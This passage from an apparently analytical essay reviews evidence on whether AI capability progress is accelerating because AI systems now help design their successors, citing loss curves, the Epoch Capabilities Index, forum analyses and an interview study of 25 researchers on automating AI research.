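Pachocki's forecast is a reason not to credit the recent fall mainly to AI designers. He thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come in quick succession as soon as 2027, as they recently did in mathematics. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that he expects AI to contribute to those discoveries. If they are still to come, the improvement in 2026 probably had other major causes.

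### Do broader measures show the same acceleration?

Loss leaves out much of what makes a model a good researcher. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and stressed that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Lorica points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

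In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress doesn't show up in a model's loss. Among models that anyone can download, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose about half as fast at constant loss as they did in the overall trend. Training after pretraining therefore contributes a lot, though Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

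Broader indices don't show the sharp change of 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use a series of output tokens. If so, a model could become much better at predicting the next token without becoming equally better at reasoning through a long problem.

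Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds strong evidence of an earlier acceleration in capability on three of four measures. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, apparently caused it. Their scores rose about two to three times as fast as those of other models.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist breaks the trend down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when AI agents weren't good enough to be the cause. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's speedup to coding agents, but nostalgebraist suspects it happened because Anthropic began large-scale training for reasoning later than OpenAI.

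dprkay (2026) gives a different reading in *dprkay's Shortform*, using a redrawn version of METR's graph of Anthropic models. The data fit quite well with a sudden jump at the company's Mythos model, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. dprkay expects that Anthropic's own use of Mythos contributed to the faster progress, but also that there is a fairly long delay before a new model's help shows up in its successors.

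The shape of the curve may eventually help to decide between these explanations. A new training method could raise the rate of progress once, after which scores would follow a steeper straight line. If better AI researchers kept increasing the rate of progress, the line would keep getting steeper. So far, nostalgebraist finds a single change of slope at each company, with roughly straight lines before and after. (A straight line on the ECI could still mean exponential growth on another scale, but the earlier straight lines began before AI agents did much research.)

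This evidence concerns the speed of progress. It can't show how design ability varies with intelligence, because the companies' staff, computing power and training methods changed along with the models.

### What AI researchers expect

AI researchers disagree about what automating AI research will lead to. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven were current or former researchers at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

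Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The participants broadly agreed that recursive improvement was possible, but academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The company researchers may know more about unpublished systems, but people who expect rapid progress may also be more likely to join such companies.

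The sample is small and probably overrepresents people with a strong interest in the subject. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and about one in seven took part. They found seven participants through publications on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight through relevant workshops and ten through recommendations and professional contacts.

The interviews show where many researchers expect design ability to come from, but they don't measure design ability, speed or labour. Seventeen interviewees described a path from better coding to autonomous research, and one company scientist said a model that is really good at coding is almost already very good at machine-learning research. A year later, AI was writing most of the code at leading companies, but the agents in Epoch AI's test still couldn't invent a training method close to the human one. The step from coding to design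 therefore looks larger than that scientist expected.
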